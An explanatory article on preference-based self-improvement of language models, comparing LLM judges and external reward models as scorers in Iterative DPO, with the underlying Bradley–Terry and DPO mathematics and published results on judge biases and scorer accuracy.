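# LLM judges and external reward models in preference-based self-improvement

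## The training loop and the two scorers

Preference-based self-improvement trains a language model on comparisons between its own answers. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a scorer ranks them, and training then updates the model's weights to make text like the better answer more probable and text like the worse answer less probable. Developers do this after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a large corpus, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers to instructions.

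The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will pick, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the second model. Because human comparisons are expensive, much of the field now uses machines to make them. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that a strong language model picks the winners in most of the popular preference datasets, though companies still treat human data as a substantial advantage.

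The policy is the language model being trained, which also generates the responses. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". The scorer ranks the responses. It may be an LLM judge, a language model that reads written criteria and outputs its judgment as text, or a reward model, a network trained on preference data to give a response a numerical score.

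### One round of the loop

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, proposed the loop under the name Iterative DPO, after its training step, direct preference optimisation. One round goes like this:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, sampling with some randomness so that they differ. Xu and colleagues drew four per prompt. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which presents a preference dataset and models built on it, drew ten for each of 20,000 prompts.
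2. The scorer rates every response.
3. The top-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the bottom-scoring response the rejected one. The responses in between go unused, and if top and bottom tie, the prompt yields no pair.
4. DPO trains the policy on the pairs.
5. The updated policy writes the responses for the next round.

When a judge scores on a coarse scale, ties reduce the number of usable preference pairs. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), Mistral-7B wrote four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and graded them itself, but each round produced only about 3,600 to 3,700 usable pairs, so more than a quarter of the prompts yielded no training data. Reward models rarely have this problem because they output decimal numbers.

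Implementations differ on which model each round starts from. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) starts from the previous round's model. Xu and colleagues instead returned to the SFT model each round and trained it on the original human preferences together with the new pairs. Their second pass raised DPO's win rate on AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark, from 50.2% to 53.6%.

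The usual explanation for why fresh samples help is coverage. A fixed dataset holds responses that some earlier model wrote, and as training changes the policy, its own responses look less and less like them. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give this as the main reason for collecting new comparisons during training in *RLHF Workflow*.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, gave ordinary DPO and Iterative DPO the same preference data, and Iterative DPO still performed better. They attribute part of the gain to the separate reward model, which ranked newly generated responses more accurately than the implicit ranking of a DPO-trained policy did. The models were small (1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters), and another reward model stood in for true human preferences, but the result suggests that a separate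 scorer can help even when it is trained on the same preference data as the policy.

### Bradley–Terry and the DPO loss

Reward models and DPO both usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of someone preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

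$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities. A reward of 1.1 therefore means little unless it is compared with the reward for another response to the same prompt.

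To train a reward model, developers take pairs of responses in which the preferred one is known and minimise $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over the dataset. The loss is large when the model scores the rejected response higher, and it shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the policy on such pairs directly, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning in the training step. RLHF looks for a policy that earns high reward without drifting far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution: take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to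 one. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry compares responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

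Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy assigns to the whole response. The ratio $\rho$ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and training widens the gap between the chosen response's ratio and the rejected one's. If a round begins with the policy and the reference model identical, both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to 0.63 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

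The loss gives a pair more weight when the policy's own implicit ranking disagrees with the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. But the loss does not account for whether a label is correct, so in self-improvement, a pair also gets extra weight when the scorer mislabels it and the policy ranks it correctly.

DPO also discards the size of the gap between the two responses' scores. *REBEL* (2024) notes that the loss in its Iterative DPO baseline uses only which response scored higher, whereas the REBEL method fits the difference in rewards. Zhang and colleagues keep this information by mixing the reward model's probabilities into the win-or-lose labels.

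### What goes into each scorer and what comes out

An LLM judge receives written instructions that state the grading criteria, the user's prompt, and either one response to grade or two to compare. It outputs text, typically a short justification followed by a score or the letter of the winner. Its ability to assess quality comes from pretraining and general instruction tuning, sometimes with additional training on grading examples. Anyone can change the criteria by rewriting the instructions.

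A reward model takes a prompt and a response, without criteria, and outputs a number without an explanation. Dong and colleagues describe the standard construction, which replaces the last layer of a fine-tuned language model with a small linear layer that outputs one score, then trains the model on preference pairs with the loss above. They also built a pairwise version that takes both responses and outputs "A" or "B". Its preference for the first response is the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B". They shuffled the order of the responses in training because such a model may otherwise favour whichever comes first. In both versions, the training labels determine what counts as good, and the scores become less trustworthy on out-of-distribution responses, meaning those unlike the training data.

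Suppose a policy writes four responses and both scorers rate them.

| Response | Judge (0 to 5) | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.2 |
| B | 4 | 1.1 |
| C | 4 | −0.4 |
| D | 5 | 0.9 |

The judge's scores give the pair D over A, and the reward model's scores give B over C. The gap between the reward model's scores for B and C is 1.1 − (−0.4) = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. If the reward model is right, people like those who labelled its training data would pick B over C about 82% of the time.

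The two scorers do not contradict each other here. Both put D ahead of A, and the reward model's gap of 0.7 gives a Bradley–Terry probability of 0.67 that D is preferred. But the judge gives B and C the same score, so it cannot order the pair that the reward model separates most widely. The judge's two-point gap between D and A also cannot be converted into a probability, because nobody has fitted its five-point scale to the Bradley–Terry formula. This difference does not carry over into DPO, which treats each pair as a plain win.

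### Three ways to be independent of the policy

An LLM judge is a self-judge if it is the same model as the policy, and an outside judge if it is a different model. People often call an outside judge or a reward model "independent", but the word can mean at least three things, and a scorer can be independent in one sense but not the others.

The scorer has separate weights, so updating the policy doesn't change the scorer's parameters. It also has separate training labels, so it learned what counts as "better" from judgements that the policy neither made nor trained on. The scorer itself is never updated, so it stays the same from the first round to the last.

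| Scorer | Separate weights | Separate training labels | No updating during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judge | No | No | No |
| Frozen copy of the starting policy, used as judge | Yes, after the policy's first update | No | Yes |
| Outside judge | Yes | Yes, apart from any overlap in training data | Yes |
| Reward model trained on the policy's own verdicts | Yes | No | Yes |
| External reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

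Here, "external reward model" means a scorer with all three properties. Many reward models lack at least one. The one in Zhang and colleagues' controlled comparison had its own weights and stayed fixed, but it learned from the same labels as the policy. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a language model chooses between two responses according to written principles, and its choices train the reward model. That reward model has its own weights, but its standard of quality comes from the language model.

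Even with separate weights, a reward model can be less independent of the policy than it seems. According to Rafailov and colleagues, developers often build the reward model from the same SFT model that the policy starts from. Both then start with what that model learned, quite possibly including some blind spots.

Whether the scorer changes during the run has its own effect on answer quality. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) corrupted some of a self-judge's labels. After the first update, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 percentage points when the judge changed along with the policy, and by 0.1 points when they froze the judge.

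### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues gave up all three kinds of independence by using the policy itself as the reward model. A month earlier, Xu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers at Meta, had used a fixed external reward model.

Their reason was that a frozen reward model cannot improve as the policy does, and one trained on human preferences may never surpass human judgement. But grading a response is itself an instruction-following task, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also become a better judge and give itself better training data in the next round.

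Self-Rewarding Language Models fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of instruction following and 1,630 examples of grading to produce the first model, M1. An earlier version of the model had written the gradings, and the researchers kept only those whose ranking agreed with human rankings. A separate, fixed chat model wrote new prompts. M1 then wrote four responses to each prompt and graded them using an instruction that awards up to five points, one at a time, for qualities such as relevance and clarity. Because the grades varied from run to run, the researchers averaged three grades for each response. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt formed a preference pair, and training M1 with DPO on 3,964 of these pairs produced M2. The same process with M2 produced 6,942 pairs for training M3.

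On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% for M1 to 15.38% for M2 and 20.44% for M3. M3 scored higher than the listed results for Claude 2, Gemini Pro and one version of GPT-4. Judging also improved, as agreement with human rankings on held-out pairs rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%.

The headline win rates are not corrected for response length, although the average response more than doubled in length between M1 and M3 and language models that grade answers tend to favour long ones. The researchers' own blind comparison, on 50 prompts, did rank the models in the same order. The models hardly improved at mathematics and logical reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign that the method mostly helps a model use what it already knows. M1 came from supervised training alone, so the "three iterations" include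 only two rounds of self-judged training. The loop also relied partly on an outside judge, Claude 2, which the researchers used to compare successive versions of the model and decide when to stop each round of training.

The improvement in judging is the result that bears on their argument, but most of it came from human-ranked examples, not self-training. Before training on the 1,630 grading examples, the fine-tuned model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. Those examples, filtered by human rankings, raised agreement to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added three more points. In a version without the examples, the model often failed to give a score in the right format, and the scores it did give bunched around 4, so the first round produced 541 usable pairs instead of 3,964.

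The researchers also did not run the same loop with a frozen reward model, so the experiment does not show that a frozen scorer limited improvement. A model that judges its own outputs loses any outside check on its labels. The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* lists spurious rewards, bias and poor calibration among the weaknesses of self-reward methods, and a model that rewards its own mistakes will make more of them.

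## What an LLM judge contributes

An LLM judge works the same way whether it is the policy itself or another model. The prompt format and how the developer reads the output matter a good deal, because the same model can judge fairly well in one format and be nearly useless in another.

### From prompt to verdict

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical way to compare two responses. The prompt gives the task and the criteria, sometimes followed by worked examples, and then the user's text, the two responses and a closing phrase such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers read the probabilities that the model assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token (the unit of text that a language model predicts), so the model does not need to write out an answer. They then rescale the two probabilities to sum to one, as Dong and colleagues did with "A" and "B" in their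 pairwise reward model. If "1" has a probability of 0.54 and "2" has 0.36, the first response gets a preference of 0.6.

The judge can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Lee and colleagues asked it to explain which response was better, added the explanation to the prompt, and then read its probabilities for the two choices. This consistently made its verdicts agree more with human preferences, while detailed criteria and worked examples helped only on some tasks.

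To score a single response, a developer can ask the judge for a rating from 1 to 10 and average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, $s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$. If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 7.1. A developer who kept only the most likely rating would record 7, and could not distinguish this response from a slightly worse one that also got a 7. Judges can also rank a list of responses or pick the best few, according to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024).

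An LLM judge's labels can be good enough to train on. Human raters preferred summaries from a policy trained on the judge's labels to the SFT model's summaries 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. In a test on helpful dialogue, the judge was the same checkpoint as the starting policy and scored responses directly during training. Raters preferred the trained policy's responses to the SFT baseline's 66% of the time.

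### Scoring one response or comparing two

Scoring four responses takes four calls to the judge, while comparing every pair in both orders takes twelve. Comparisons can also be inconsistent. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found this in 10.8% of cases with Llama-3-8B as the judge and 7.6% with the 70B version.

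The main drawback of scores is that they often tie. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100 and then compare the same pairs directly. The scores tied on 59.8% of pairs and the direct comparisons on 3.9%. When the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one response, GPT-5 picked that response in 78.5% of direct comparisons, so it was not just guessing. Choosing by score captured 21.1% of the improvement that perfect selection would give over random choice, and choosing by comparison captured 61.2%. Some easy pairs in the set inflate these figures, and the gains were less consistent when the task was to choose among four responses.

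Landesberg also shows that correlation across a whole dataset can overstate how well a judge compares responses to the same prompt. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across the whole dataset, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, since some prompts get worse answers from every model. Self-improvement depends on comparisons within a prompt, so 0.27 is the relevant figure.

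The argument against direct comparison is that it magnifies trivial differences. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing response in a pair to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. This reversed about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of verdicts based on separate scores. Separate scores may be more stable partly because they are coarse, since the judges gave identical scores to between 85% and 93% of pairs that were equally good by design. Coarseness doesn't explain all of the stability, though, because when an assertive response broke the user's formatting instructions, separate scores still put it below the compliant one, while direct comparisons became much less accurate.

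Comparison still looks like the better default for building preference pairs. Ties leave the loop with fewer usable pairs, and samples from one policy probably differ less in style than these deliberate rewrites.

### Why the judge sees each pair twice

Judges often favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Averaging the judge's preferences over both orders gives each response the same benefit from position. For example, suppose a judge gives response X a preference of 0.8 when X comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. X wins in the first order and loses in the second, but its average is 0.6, so it wins narrowly overall.

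Some developers instead call a tie whenever the two orders disagree. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this rule on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3% because the rule turned correct verdicts into ties, which Soumik counted as errors. In a training loop, a tie does less damage than a wrong verdict because it drops the pair instead of mislabeling it.

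It is less clear whether the best models still need swapping. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measured how many more verdicts changed when the responses swapped places than when the same prompt was sent again. The difference was 37 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 in 100 for GPT-4o, both older judges, and at most 6 in 100 for five 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

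Other recent tests found much larger effects from swapping the order of the responses. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries reversed 24% to 53% of forced choices, depending on the judge (GPT-OSS-120b was lowest and DeepSeek-V3.1 highest). In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, eight judges had an average swap error of 31.4%. These results may not conflict with the lower ones, because the tests used different models and did not subtract random changes, and close pairs are presumably easier to flip.

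Swapping the order of the responses matters most with small judge models, which many self-improvement experiments use. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B-Instruct, against 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The direction of the bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second response while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no bias, so a fixed correction for first-position bias would not work for every judge.

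Scoring one response at a time replaces this problem with a smaller version of it. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges favour certain places in the list of possible scores, so the order in which a prompt lists "1" to "5" can affect the grade.

### When style is the task and when it is a distraction

Suppose a user asks for a formal refusal of a supplier's offer in under 60 words, and the policy writes two.

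- **Response A:** "Thank you for your proposal of 3 March. After careful review, we have decided not to proceed. We appreciate the time you spent preparing it and wish you success."
- **Response B:** "Hey Sam! Thanks so much for sending this over, the team loved it! Sadly we're going to pass this time, but let's grab a coffee soon!"

Both refuse the offer, and both are well under the limit, at 29 and 26 words. Only the tone separates them, and A should win because the user asked for a formal tone. A judge that ignored style would get this wrong. (A few lines of code could check the word limit more reliably than any judge, but not the formality.)

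Now suppose the user asks what a coat cost before a 20% discount brought it down to £80. One response says "£100, because £80 is 80% of the original price." The other has a friendly opening, a heading and three numbered steps, adds 20% to £80, and gives the answer in bold as £96. The judge should give the second response no credit for its presentation, because its answer is wrong.

A judge can in principle handle both cases, because it reads the instruction along with the response and can work out which qualities matter for that instruction. The developer can also specify them in the prompt, without new labels or retraining, for example by telling the judge to check correctness first and to consider tone only if the user asked for a particular one. Lee and colleagues used the same family of general-purpose models to label summaries for quality and dialogue for helpfulness and for harmlessness,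 with different instructions for each. In the harmlessness task, 88% of responses from the policy trained on the judge's labels were rated harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels.

The judge can also give reasons, which might show a developer, for example, that it misunderstood the discount. But these reasons may leave out what influenced the verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and Rohban (2025) attached made-up labels to responses, such as "expert" or "LLM" for the source and "new" or "old" for the date. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash favoured responses with the "expert" and "new" labels without acknowledging the labels' influence. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the judge was unbiased.

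### How often style outweighs substance

Early results for LLM judges were bad. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges to rate responses on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness, and then overall. Across the models tested, the style rating had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall rating, which suggests that the judges didn't weigh the five criteria equally. That alone doesn't show that style caused the verdicts, since better models may do well on everything. A second experiment tested the effect of style more directly, and found that changing one important fact in each response lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the responses in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

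Formatting still sways more recent judges. Soumik gave five of them pairs with the same content in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and in plain prose. Four chose markdown between 73% and 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, close to the 57% for two human annotators on a sample of 30 pairs. Having the judge reason step by step reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Because the content was the same, the test shows only which format a judge would favour in a close call, not whether formatting would make a worse answer win.

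*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges score a strong research idea in plain language above a hollow or flawed version in grand or overconfident language. A model wrote the variants from 600 ideas taken from papers. Four general-purpose judges scored the strong idea higher only 55% of the time on average, but results varied widely. Qwen3.5-4B did so 85% to 94% of the time, depending on the background reading it received, and Llama-3.1-8B 1% to 25%. Larger models were not always more resistant to hype, as a larger Qwen model did worse than Qwen3.5-4B.

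Style explains only part of these failures. On pairs that differed in substance without the added hype, the same judges scored the stronger idea higher only 50% of the time. Ties counted as failures in both tests, so some failures came from scores too coarse to separate the ideas. Prompting the judges to think about style before scoring barely helped (57%). A small trained model that identified each idea's style and prompted the judge to discount it raised the figure to 90%.

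The best evidence on the newest judges comes from Lukassen and colleagues, who show that these models still react strongly to presentation. They used pairs of correct answers to maths or science questions in which one answer was clearer, then padded one of the answers or rewrote it in an emotional tone. The five 2026 models picked the clearer answer 94% to 98% of the time before these changes and 77% to 84% of the time afterwards. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, whereas the newer judges penalise them, sometimes rejecting the better answer as a result. Some of the changed verdicts could be reasonable, because an emotional rewrite may itself make an answer less clear. The test also does not show judges preferring a wrong answer to a right one.

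Reward models have similar weaknesses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a strong reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, highly susceptible to several such biases. Judges also have a bias towards their own writing, which a later section covers.

### When a judge cannot do the job

A more basic problem is that weak judges often produce no usable verdict. In *Preference-Strength-Aware Self-Improving Alignment with Generative Preference Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked judges against human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions. The judges scored one response at a time on a five-point scale, much as in Self-Rewarding Language Models. The last column below is calculated from the others.

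| Judge | Correct | Wrong preference | False tie | Wrong format | Correct when it named a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.2% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 48.5% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 31.2% | 11.4% | 30.8% | 26.6% | 73% |
| Llama-2-70B-Instruct | 20.0% | 9.3% | 31.4% | 39.3% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.7% | 11.6% | 25.5% | 7.2% | 83% |

The 79.8% error rate is for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and does not describe LLM judges in general. The paper's introduction describes the 48.5% and 25.3% as shares of the errors, but in the results table they are shares of all judgments. As shares of the errors, they would be about 61% and 32%.

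About 23% of the pairs that reach training would have the wrong label, not 79.8%. Ties and unreadable scores produce no pairs, so the pairs would come only from the 20.2% of comparisons with correct preferences and the 6.0% with wrong ones. That is still a lot of noise, but the larger loss is the about three-quarters of comparisons that produce no pairs.

Better instruction-following fixes only part of this problem. Llama-3.1-70B made far fewer format errors than the 8B model but produced just as many false ties.

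### Using the strength of a preference

Zhai and colleagues instead show the model both responses, ask which is better, and read the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B", with the responses presented in both orders. The format errors disappear because the model no longer has to write a score, and ties become rare because two probabilities are almost never exactly equal. They call the winner's average probability the preference strength, and found that stronger preferences agreed with human ones more often.

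They then use this number in training. Let $p$ be the preference strength and $p_\theta$ the policy's own implicit preference for the chosen response, which is the sigmoid term inside the DPO loss. Their loss, called preference-strength-aware optimisation (PSO), is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,p \log p_\theta + (1-p)\log(1-p_\theta)\,\big]$$

With $p = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. The update on each pair is proportional to $p - p_\theta$, so it stops when the two match. At the start of training $p_\theta$ is 0.5, so DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. PSO gives a weight of 0.45 to a pair with a strength of 0.95, but only 0.1 to a pair with a strength of 0.6. DPO also keeps pushing the policy's preference towards 1, however doubtful the label, while PSO would stop at 0.6 for the second pair.

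The model's probabilities were too close to 0.5, so the researchers raised them before training. They linearly rescaled the range from 0.5 to 1 so that it ran from a chosen value $\eta$ to 1. With $\eta = 0.7$, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.76.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each prompt, judged them itself, and trained on the pair with the strongest preference. On AlpacaEval 2.0, one round raised its length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the advantage of long answers, from 22.9% to 43.7%. The best published figures for Self-Rewarding and its successor Meta-Rewarding were 35.5% and 39.4%, each after four rounds. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical questions, the win rate rose from 20.6% to 29.2%, close to Meta-Rewarding's 29.1%. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, so these results could share some of the biases described above.

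Most of the gain came from the new question and not from the new loss.

| Labels and training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, DPO | 28.2% | 2,197 |
| Separate scores, PSO loss | 30.1% | 2,158 |
| A/B comparison, DPO | 41.7% | 2,275 |
| A/B comparison, PSO loss without rescaling | 35.7% | 2,050 |
| A/B comparison, full PSO | 43.7% | 1,993 |

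Switching from scores to comparisons while keeping DPO added 13.5 points. The PSO loss then added two more points and made the answers 12% shorter. Without the rescaling, though, the PSO loss did worse than plain DPO, so a judge's raw probabilities can be a poor guide to how much each pair should count.

Preference strength can also reduce the damage from style, but not in every case. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text, most of them fine-tuned from ordinary language models. In most of the tests, an irrelevant cue reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 and only 3% of those above 0.9. A PSO-style loss would therefore give little weight to many of the vulnerable pairs. However, an emotional tone or an invented citation on the better answer reversed even confident verdicts. Some cues also moved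 the probability without changing the winner, which would still change how much a pair counts in this kind of training.

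## What an independent reward model contributes

A self-judge can only apply what the policy has already learned about quality. A better prompt may help it use that knowledge, but can't supply human ratings that were missing from the policy's training. An external reward model has learned from such ratings.

### Labels from outside the loop

Suppose people dislike answers that restate the question first, but the policy has not learned this. A self-judge will probably give such answers full marks, and the policy will keep writing them. A reward model trained on comparisons in which people rejected these answers will score them lower, so they will tend to become the rejected responses in the preference pairs. Training on those pairs can then teach the policy a human preference it had not learned at the start.

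A reward model's abilities depend on its base model as well as its labels. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several base models on two preference datasets. One dataset helped more with safety and with spotting off-topic answers, the other with factual accuracy. In mathematics, the base model mattered far more than the dataset, and reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B outscored some built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. A reward model built from the same model as the policy may therefore share the policy's mathematical mistakes, however good the labels are.

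A reward model also gives every response a graded score, and the gap between two scores can guide training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) notes that some rejected responses are only slightly worse than the chosen ones, yet DPO still pushes them down. Its alternative, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), stops pushing once the policy's implicit preference for the chosen response matches the Bradley–Terry probability computed from the two rewards. The update is the same as with the PSO loss, except that the target comes from the reward model's scores instead of a judge's probabilities. In the earlier four-response example, the targets would be 0.82 for B over C and 0.67 for D over A.

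After one stage of DPO, NVIDIA's model followed every checkable instruction on 61.7% of prompts, and three rounds of RPO raised this to 79.9%. The RPO rounds also used more data than the DPO stage (300,000 pairs against 160,000), so the RPO loss may not account for the whole gain.

Reward models also take less compute to run. They read a response and output a score, whereas a judge that reasons has to write text for every verdict, and comparing responses in pairs can require many more verdicts. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a later NVIDIA report, describes training with 16 responses per prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 calls to the judge, so the researchers arranged the responses in a ring and compared each one only with the next, which took 16. A reward model would also need 16 calls, but much shorter ones. However, training the reward model first requires collecting human comparisons.

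The reward model's standard also stays the same across rounds, so a response that scores 1.1 in the first round will score 1.1 in the third. A frozen judge has the same advantage, as Zhu and colleagues' experiment with corrupted labels showed, so stability alone is no reason to train a reward model. Stability can also be a drawback, because a reward model that overrates some habit will overrate it in every round.

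### NVIDIA's switch from a judge to a reward model

NVIDIA tried both an LLM judge and a reward model while building Nemotron-4 340B. Several intermediate versions of the model wrote responses to each prompt. Where a known answer or a short program could show which response was right, NVIDIA used that. For the other prompts in the early datasets, NVIDIA had an LLM judge compare two responses in both orders and kept the pair only if the two verdicts matched.

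For later datasets, NVIDIA used its own reward model, trained on about 10,000 human-annotated examples from HelpSteer2. The model rates each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the reward is a weighted sum of the five ratings.

NVIDIA switched because of results on RewardBench, a benchmark in which the scorer picks the better of two responses, so random guessing would have an accuracy of 0.5. In the Chat-Hard category, where the two responses are difficult to tell apart, the reward model's accuracy was 0.87 and the judge's was 0.54.

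The 33-point gap on Chat-Hard was a good reason to drop this particular judge, which did little better than guessing, but it is a poor estimate of how far reward models were ahead of judges in general. NVIDIA's comparison table lists Chat-Hard scores of 74.3% for one version of GPT-4 and 80.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the reward model led the better of these judges by about 6 points. On a part of RewardBench made up of older preference datasets, the reward model scored 67.4%, below all three GPT-4 versions in the table. NVIDIA said this was probably because it had not trained the model on data from those sets.

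NVIDIA has since changed scorers again. *Nemotron 3 Nano* and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) both use a large Qwen3 model that reasons about two responses before scoring them. NVIDIA first trained this model on human preferences, so the scoring still relies on human data even though the model replaced the plain reward model.

### Which scorer is more accurate

RewardBench no longer separates good scorers well. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), scores are close to the maximum, and in many of the benchmark's maths pairs only the preferred solution puts its final answer in a box. A reward model trained on similarly formatted data could pick the right solution without checking the maths. Test prompts have also leaked into training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the developers of the Skywork reward models, a widely used open series, removed 4,957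 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

RewardBench 2 is harder. In most of its categories the scorer has to find the one correct response among four, so guessing gets 25%, and about 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users. Malik and colleagues' results include these:

| Scorer | Overall | Factual accuracy | Maths | Safety | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
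| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B reward model) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 |

An 8-billion-parameter reward model thus beat much larger general-purpose models overall, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was well ahead of it at maths.

The size of the lead depends on the judge. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists GPT-4o at 64.9 on the same benchmark and the newer Qwen3.5-27B at 81.1, only three points behind the Skywork model. Qwen3.5-27B reached 85.0, slightly ahead of the Skywork model, when it could use grading procedures and tools as needed, such as checklists and a program for running code. Without these aids, the larger Qwen3.5-122B scored 79.0, lower than the 27B model.

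Many self-improvement experiments train small policies, so when assessing self-judging, it is fairer to compare the reward model with a judge of about the same size. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the 8B Skywork-V2 reward model and Qwen3-8B on five preference benchmarks, and the reward model scored 15 to 25 points higher on each. Swapping the order of the responses changed 22% of Qwen3-8B's decisions and 0.2% of the reward model's. When the correct response was the shorter one, Qwen3-8B picked the longer one 34% of the time and the reward model did so 8% of the time.

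Qwen3-8B had to answer within 64 tokens and without reasoning first, which may have hurt its performance but probably doesn't explain most of the gap. In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five judges with and without reasoning on pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions. Reasoning improved four of them by 0.6 to 1.7 points and made Qwen3-8B about a point worse. Reasoning may help more in mathematics, because a judge that works through the problem can check the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, beat the Skywork model by 12 points there, but it may simply be better at maths.

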